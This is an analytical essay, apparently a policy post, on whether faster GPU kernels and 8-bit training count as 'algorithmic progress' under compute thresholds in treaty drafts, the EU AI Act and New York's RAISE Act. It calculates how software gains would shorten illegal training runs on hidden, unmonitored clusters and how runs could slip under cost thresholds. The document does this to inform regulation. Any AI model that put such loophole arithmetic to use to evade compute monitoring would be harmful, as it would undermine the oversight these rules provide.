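The Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement day to day, and one of its divisions would settle such questions by classifying restricted research as either controlled, which means monitored, or banned. The draft prohibits publishing, teaching and funding banned research, as well as doing it. Engineers who share their kernels openly would need to know how their work was classified.

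The draft would also limit training runs above 10^22 FLOP to techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before training began. A new 8-bit recipe would probably need to be on that list even if research on it were legal. It is less clear whether a new kernel would, since the draft doesn't define "technique".

### From fewer operations to smaller clusters

Scher and colleagues would also require any connected set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. They argue that if the number of operations needed for a capability falls threefold a year, the cluster size above which monitoring is required must fall threefold a year too.

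This step from operations to chips is valid only if each chip keeps performing the same number of useful operations per hour. If utilization improves or developers adopt shorter number formats, the clusters have to shrink faster.

In the notes on the hardware limit, Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

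| 16 H100s running at | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 20% utilization | 37 days | 10 years |
| 16-bit, 50% utilization | 15 days | 4 years |
| 8-bit, 20% utilization | 18 days | 5 years |
| 8-bit, 50% utilization | 7.3 days | 2 years |

Software alone can shorten an illegal training run from ten years to two. The draft's unit of capacity, the H100-equivalent, doesn't capture this. It rates chips by peak speed multiplied by the number of bits, so newer chips use up more of the allowance. But a cluster's rating doesn't depend on its utilization or on whether it runs in 16 bits or 8.

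Gains in learning efficiency multiply these gains. After a year of threefold progress, matching today's 10^24 FLOP models would take 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the 16 chips could do the training in about eight months instead of two years. Scher's separate estimate of how quickly others catch up with an existing capability is much higher, with a median of 16-fold a year. After a year at that rate, the training would take about 46 days.

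The draft allows the Coalition Technical Body to propose changes to the training limits and the cluster limit. In an emergency, its director could change them immediately for 30 days. A better learning method would be a reason to lower both, but a faster kernel only the cluster limit. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal groups these cases together when it states that advances in AI algorithms and hardware "lower the bar" to training a potentially lethal AI, although better hardware wouldn't lower a bar measured in operations.

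Article VII would let the Coalition Technical Body restrict the numerical precision of chips so that inspectors could tell AI work from other computing. Training a model would be slow in a data center that could use only long number formats.

### When Europe may move its threshold

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

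Paragraph 3 of the article requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, given developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Of these two, only algorithmic improvements change the number of operations needed to reach a given capability.

Suppose a model with some worrying capability takes slightly more than 10^25 FLOP to train. On H100s at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at an illustrative $2 per hour. The table shows the effect of doubling either kind of efficiency.

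| Change | Operations for the same capability | Cost | Does the presumption still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | $14 million | Yes |
| Better learning method | 5 × 10^24 | $7 million | No |
| Twice as many operations per dollar from hardware | 10^25 | $7 million | Yes |

In the second row, an equally capable model falls below the threshold, and the Commission would have to halve the threshold to cover it. In the third row, the model stays above the threshold, but more developers can afford to train one, so the number of regulated models is likely to grow.

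Hardware efficiency may still justify an amendment, depending on the threshold's purpose. Cheaper hardware is no reason to change a threshold meant to regulate every model above a fixed level of capability. But it is a reason to raise one meant to single out the most advanced models, because models that were once exceptional become common. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The two developments named in the law could therefore justify opposite changes to the threshold, and paragraph 3 doesn't specify a direction for either.

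Article 51 doesn't define "algorithmic improvements" or "increased hardware efficiency", and a faster kernel could count as either. Epoch AI used the second name for such gains in its older forecasting tool. The label doesn't affect the Commission's powers, because the law lists both developments only as examples, but it could affect what the Commission decides. If officials called the kernel an algorithmic improvement and lowered the threshold, they would be correcting for a fall in operations that hadn't happened. An 8-bit recipe would give them even less reason to lower the threshold.

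The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that a compute threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and that lawmakers should provide a way to update it. One reason to update it is that algorithmic innovation could greatly reduce the compute needed to train an advanced model. If the threshold counts operations, this is a concern about learning efficiency.

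### New York's dollar threshold

New York's RAISE Act, the frontier AI law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, briefly combined operations and dollars in one test. Its original text applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A developer had to have spent over $5 million on one such model and over $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

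If a law covers only models that exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, a faster kernel can exempt a model from it. In 16-bit arithmetic on H100s at 40% utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at $2 per hour. If better kernels raise utilization to 60%, the cost falls to $94 million. A run slightly above 10^26 operations would then exceed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, although the model and its risks are the same.

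Chip rents could have the same effect. At 50% utilization, the run would have cost $95 million at the October 2025 rent of $1.70 per hour, but $132 million at the March 2026 rent of $2.35. The law would have regulated the model only at the March 2026 rent.

The original act also covered models distilled from frontier models. Training such a model takes so few operations and so little money that the model would have fallen below both thresholds.

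The dollar tests never took effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, before the law's start date of 1 January 2027. The final version applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting later fine-tuning. The law firm Davis Polk notes that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same threshold.

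The stricter duties for large developers now depend on revenue. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) puts the new threshold at $500 million, the figure that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists for annual revenue under California's SB 53. Neither state now combines its operation threshold with a training-cost threshold, so a cheaper training run no longer takes a model out of either law. A better learning method can still do so if it brings an equally capable model below 10^26 operations.

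### How many operations is an 8-bit operation?

A threshold measured in operations needs a rule for counting operations in different number formats. Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a single-precision, or 32-bit, floating-point operation. Taken literally, this definition excludes most of the arithmetic in modern training, which uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A more sensible reading would convert other formats to 32-bit equivalents, perhaps in proportion to their bit length, but the draft has no conversion rule.

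The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher. It doesn't explain how to calculate the equivalent. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, a 32-bit operation counts as two. An 8-bit operation would convert to half an operation but still count as one, because the actual number is higher, so using a format shorter than 16 bits doesn't reduce the count.

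DeepSeek-V3 is a useful example because its developers trained it mostly in 8 bits, with about 3 × 10^24 operations. The table treats all of these as 8-bit operations, then shows how each rule would count the same number of 32-bit operations.

| Rule | 3 × 10^24 operations in 8 bits count as | 3 × 10^24 operations in 32 bits count as |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, read literally | 0 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Miotti, converted by number of bits | 7.5 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 |
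| Scher and colleagues | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51, with no adjustment for format | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| New York and California, with no adjustment for format | 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |

Both drafts set their upper limit at 10^24. DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal under Scher and colleagues' rule and legal under either reading of Miotti's definition in the table.

The rule also affects whether an 8-bit recipe looks like progress. By the earlier rough estimate, 8-bit training needs up to 10% more operations than 16-bit training to reach the same loss. Under a conversion by number of bits, each 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. At 10% more operations, the counted total would fall to 1.10/2, or 55% of the 16-bit total, which looks like a 1.8-fold gain in learning efficiency. Under Scher and colleagues' rule, the total would rise by 10%, giving a developer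 close to the limit a reason to avoid 8-bit training even though it saves chip time.

The New York and California laws count "integer or floating-point operations," so they also cover training that uses whole-number arithmetic. Article 51 mentions only floating-point operations and could miss such training.

Article 51 also refers to the computation "used" for training, without specifying whether that means the operations a model requires or all those the chips execute. With full recomputation, a run that requires 8 × 10^24 operations would execute 1.07 × 10^25, so the presumption would apply only if all executed operations count.

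### Proposals to pace AI research

More recent proposals deal with the speed of AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which asks the US government to support tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI systems increasingly do the engineering that raises both kinds of efficiency, but the letter doesn't define efficiency research or algorithmic progress.

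AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level. One of its proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities.

A share of a company's compute is in effect a share of its chip time, so if better kernels doubled utilization, the 5% left for training would perform twice as many operations without breaking the rule. A better learning method would get more capability from each operation. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares, which could correct for both. It also acknowledges that human engineers would still find ways to run models more efficiently even if companies had to spend all their compute on serving customers.

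Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems improving AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this delay hopelessly inadequate. Amodei has said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

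The commitment defines the research by its aim, and that definition is hard to apply to a kernel. If engineers ask the new model for a faster kernel to reduce a training bill, they aren't obviously trying to improve capabilities. But if the company then uses the saved chip time for a longer run, its next model will be more capable. An 8-bit recipe raises the same problem, since it makes each operation slightly less useful but lets the company run more of them on the same budget.

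Another of the AI Futures Project's proposals would allow only models at least nine months old to conduct or assist AI research. Auditors would similarly have to decide whether a newer model that tunes kernels is assisting research or just maintaining software.

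## Should kernels and number formats count? The arguments

To decide whether tuning a kernel is restricted research, an auditor needs to know the restriction's purpose. A faster kernel is harmless if the purpose is to stop AI from becoming more capable under a fixed limit on operations. But it undermines a restriction meant to keep dangerous AI too expensive for most groups to build, because it lowers that cost. Lawmakers could also write a separate rule for kernels.

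### The narrow view: progress at a fixed number of operations

The argument for the narrow meaning assumes a cap on training operations. Governments that impose a cap still have to limit some research, because better learning methods would let developers train more capable models without exceeding it. A faster kernel doesn't have this effect, since the same operations produce the same model. Limits on research should therefore not cover kernels.

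Scher and colleagues include the first premise in the notes to their treaty draft, but they don't draw the narrow conclusion, because they would also restrict anything that makes AI more efficient to train. Byrnes comes closer to that conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he counts restored utilization as more compute rather than as algorithmic progress, though he is proposing a way to measure progress, not a law.

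Kernels are also used in work that the draft permits. Companies could keep running existing models, and the draft encourages AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. A faster kernel makes both cheaper. Scher and colleagues want their research restrictions to be as narrow as possible. An exemption for kernels would also be fairly easy to check. Inspectors could train a small model with the old kernel and again with the new one, then compare the losses.

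### What faster software does for sixteen chips

The first objection to the narrow view is that faster software makes a cap on operations harder to enforce. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored because an illegal training run on so few chips would take impractically long, and faster software shortens that run.

The draft rates 16 H100-equivalents at 1.584 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, the time they need to reach the limit of 10^24 operations is:

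time = 10^24 / (1.584 × 10^16 × 0.4) ≈ 1.58 × 10^8 seconds, or 5.0 years

The next table changes only the software.

| Software on 16 H100-equivalents | Useful operations per second | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilization | 6.3 × 10^15 | 5.0 years |
| 16-bit, 60% utilization | 9.5 × 10^15 | 3.3 years |
| 8-bit, 22% faster than the first row, as in Nvidia's test | 7.7 × 10^15 | 4.1 years |
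| 8-bit, twice as fast as the first row | 1.3 × 10^16 | 2.5 years |
| 8-bit, 100% utilization | 3.2 × 10^16 | 1.0 year |

The 8-bit rows count each operation in full, as the draft does. The draft's own estimate, two years, falls between the last two rows.

A learning gain has a wider effect. If a new method makes learning three times as efficient, the permitted 10^24 operations achieve as much as 3 × 10^24 did before. That is the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run, so any developer with a monitored data center could legally train an equally capable model. The 10^24-operation run would take 29 days on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. A kernel that raised utilization to 60% would cut this to about 20 days, but the model would be no better.

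*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two problems that follow from more efficient training. The cap on operations has to be lowered, and dangerous training becomes possible on small clusters that nobody monitors. A faster kernel causes only the second problem.

The second problem may still be serious. Few secret projects would wait 3.3 years for a training run, but a project might have more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would need 292 days to reach 10^24 operations in 16 bits at 40% utilization. If 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed and better kernels raised utilization to 60%, the same cluster would need 97 days.

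Defenders of the narrow view can reply that governments should lower the cluster limit instead of restricting kernels. Barnett suggests a lower limit as one response to distributed training, and it would also counter faster software. To keep the illegal run at five years, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about 11 if utilization rose to 60%, or to 8 if 8-bit arithmetic doubled the speed. Scher and colleagues mention 8 as a possible limit. With 8 chips, the run would take two years even with perfect 8-bit software, a duration they consider somewhat impractical for 16 chips today.

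A drawback of this reply is that a lower limit makes tracking harder and more intrusive, as Barnett warns. Eight H100s fit in a single server. Barnett also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, but software that recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them lets a larger model fit in the same memory.

### More experiments and new designs

A faster kernel also lets researchers run more experiments per chip-hour, and some experiments lead to better learning methods. Barnett (2025) studied the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) puts the corresponding limit on total computation at around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% utilization in 16 bits perform that many operations in 3.7 days, so they could complete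 about 100 projects of this size in a year, or 150 at 60% utilization.

A 50% increase in experiments would probably bring a smaller increase in discoveries. The innovations on Barnett's list needed such different amounts of compute that even doubling a compute cap would allow few more of them. Scher adds that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need tests big enough for inspectors to notice. How much a shortage of compute slows AI research is not publicly known. The figure of 100 projects a year is also too high in practice, because Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments.

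The research limits are meant to do more than keep capability down at a fixed number of operations, so the first premise of the narrow argument is incomplete. The draft restricts the design of better chips, even though a faster chip, like a faster kernel, gets the same model from the same operations. Scher and colleagues explain that a data center with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. Someone could also defend the narrow view by arguing that a ban on new learning methods would already cover whatever the extra experiments produced, but the chip restrictions show that the draft doesn't rely on that ban alone.

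A third objection is that kernels can make new model designs practical, as FlashAttention did for long texts. Suppose a published design needs half as many operations as a standard transformer but runs at 10% utilization instead of 40%. It takes twice as many chip-hours, so nobody uses it. Then an engineer writes a kernel that raises its utilization to 40%, and the design takes half as many chip-hours as the transformer. The narrow rule exempts the kernel, and restricting research on the design would come too late because the design is already public. Inspectors could still refuse to approve the design for runs above 10^22 operations in monitored facilities, but not in hidden clusters.

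### The broad view: anything that lowers the cost

The argument for the broad meaning is that the number of groups able to build a dangerous model depends on the cost of training. Anything that cuts that cost should therefore count, whether or not it changes the number of operations.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes an access effect, in which more groups can reach a given level of performance as the required investment falls. The paper's example is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

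PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, expects that people will eventually be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of "training algorithms / runtime improvements", and lists limits on better hardware separately. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* also uses the term algorithmic progress broadly, including both FlashAttention and mixture-of-experts models as examples of what governments should prevent. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, a wider version of the treaty clause on research, covers improvements in the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use".

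Cheaper training also has what *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* calls a performance effect. Developers who spend as much as before get better models, and the biggest spenders still reach new capabilities first. An enforced cap on operations would block this effect for kernels, because developers couldn't legally spend the savings on a longer run. The laws in New York and California attach duties to large training runs but don't prohibit them, so a developer there can spend the savings from a faster kernel on more operations and train a more capable model. The broad view is therefore more persuasive where no cap exists.

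Taken literally, though, the broad view also covers cheaper electricity, lower chip prices and routine software updates. Cheaper electricity hardly matters. An H100 at full speed draws about 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so halving the price would take less than 2% off a rent of $2 per hour. A fall in chip prices can matter much more, but it isn't AI research.

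A more careful version of the rule would cover only advances in AI methods, as Miotti's definition does, and only large ones. This would exclude electricity prices, chip prices, and the PyTorch update that made one training contest 9% faster. But small gains multiply, and eight updates of 9% each would double the speed. A regulator could deal with this by comparing all software with a fixed baseline, but then the eighth update might break the rule even though it was no more important than the first.

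Another objection is that gains from better kernels have a ceiling, so even hardware improvements would overtake them before long. A developer at 40% utilization could gain at most a factor of 2.5 by raising it to 100%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware price-performance improves about 1.3-fold a year, which would match that gain in about three and a half years.

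The ceiling makes a ban on kernel research less valuable, but not worthless. If a treaty stopped research on learning methods and chips, delivery software would be one of the few remaining ways to make training cheaper. Whether a one-time gain of this size mattered would depend on how close a hidden project already was to building a dangerous model.

A broad rule would also be hard to apply. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, the main hardware companies have around a million employees, and the world has 47 million professional software developers. A rule about learning methods mostly concerns the first group, but one that covered compilers and mathematical software would also affect the other two, as well as fields outside AI. For example, an engineer who speeds up matrix multiplication for weather simulations may also speed up AI training.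 Scher notes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

Monitoring chips wouldn't detect much of this work either. According to Barnett's study, the FlashAttention project used hardware with a peak of 2,540 TFLOP/s, less than three H100s provide. Some delivery research does need large clusters. Researchers tested ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training state among many chips, on hardware with a peak of 50,000 TFLOP/s, over three times the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. But learning methods can be just as hard to detect. The transformer project used only 85 TFLOP/s.

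A rule restricting publication, which is PauseAI's focus, would avoid some of these difficulties, because inspectors can see what people publish. It would also stop faster kernels from spreading to small groups, whose access to them is the main concern of people who hold the broad view. But large companies could keep developing kernels in private, so the rule would widen their lead.

### Separate rules for methods, software and chips

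A treaty could name learning methods, delivery software and chip design as three separate categories, instead of either counting kernels as algorithmic progress or ignoring them. The argument for this is that gains in each category weaken different safeguards, so a rule designed for one will often be wrong for another.

| Category | Example | Safeguard it weakens | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
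| Learning methods | A better rule for adjusting parameters | The cap on operations and the limit on unmonitored clusters | Restrict the research, and lower both limits if a better method spreads |
| Delivery software | A faster kernel | The limit on unmonitored clusters | Permit most of the research, and adjust the cluster limit to the fastest known software |
| Chip design | A chip that uses less power per operation | Detection of data centers by their electricity use | Control design and production, and rate clusters by capacity instead of by number of chips |

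The draft by Scher and colleagues already separates training methods from chip design, but it has no general clause for delivery software. Distributed training would need to stay an exception to the permissive rule for software, because it can join many small, legal clusters into one large one.

Kernels also don't fit clearly into the usual division between hardware and algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes training in two steps, in which hardware price-performance turns dollars into operations and algorithmic efficiency turns operations into performance. A faster kernel is software, but it belongs to the first step because it gets more operations from each dollar. The paper also attributes part of the improvement in hardware to shorter number formats, even though developers may need to change their training methods to use them. A third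 category for delivery software would remove the need to classify kernels as either hardware or learning methods.

Separate treatment has the strongest case of the three. It is consistent with both the narrow view's point that a kernel is no reason to lower a cap on operations and the broad view's point that cheaper training on small clusters can be dangerous. Permitting kernels still leaves some risk from additional experiments. The main practical difficulty with separate treatment is that many innovations fit more than one category.

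### Two numbers for a mixed case

An 8-bit recipe can change both how fast a chip works and how well the model learns. Developers may also design a sparse model together with the kernels that run it. If regulators relied on labels, a company could call a new training method a kernel to avoid the stricter rule.

Regulators could instead ask developers to report two measurements rather than a single "efficiency" gain. One is the loss after a fixed number of required operations, compared with the loss of a standard method. The other is how many of those operations a fixed chip performs per hour.

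Byrnes's example of a new chip whose shorter number format cuts the price of training 1.3-fold shows how this would work. Suppose the format uses 8 bits and the chip can also run the old 16-bit method. Testing both methods on this chip keeps the difference between the old and new hardware out of the comparison. The results might look like this:

| Measurement | 16-bit method | 8-bit recipe |
|---|---|---|
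| Loss after 2 × 10^22 operations | 2.600 | 2.604 |
| Useful operations per chip-hour, relative to 16-bit | 1.00 | 1.38 |

These numbers are invented. By Gundlach and colleagues' scaling curve for the transformer, the recipe needs about 6% more operations to get back to a loss of 2.600, so its learning efficiency is 1/1.06, or 0.94 times that of the 16-bit method. Its delivery efficiency is 1.38 times as high. Their product is the 1.3-fold saving in chip time, but the separate numbers are more useful to a regulator. The change in learning efficiency gives no reason to lower the cap on operations, but the gain in delivery efficiency is a reason to reconsider the cluster limit. That limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about 12 to keep the time needed for an equally capable model the same.

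A sparse model with its own kernels needs to be tested with ordinary kernels as well. Suppose the design halves the number of operations but, with its special kernels, performs only 0.8 times as many useful operations per chip-hour as a dense model. Multiplying 2.0 by 0.8 gives a 1.6-fold saving in chip time. With ordinary kernels, the second number might be 0.5, and the design would save nothing. Reporting both speeds would show regulators that the design saves chip time only with its special kernels, which would not be reported under a narrow rule.

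Developers could submit these measurements when inspectors review their research plans or results, two of the verification methods that Scher proposes. But measuring the loss could take a lot of computation. In Agrusa and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of 4-bit recipes settled only well after 150 billion tokens. Training their dense model with 8 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 7.2 × 10^21 operations, just below the level at which the draft requires monitoring. The full run of a trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10^22 operations, so a developer would need approval under the draft to run such a test.

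Small tests could also miss gains that grow with scale, so regulators would want results from several model sizes. Measured speed depends on the chip, because a kernel written for one chip generation may not speed up another. An authority worried about hidden clusters would have to test on the chips it expects to find there, including consumer GPUs.
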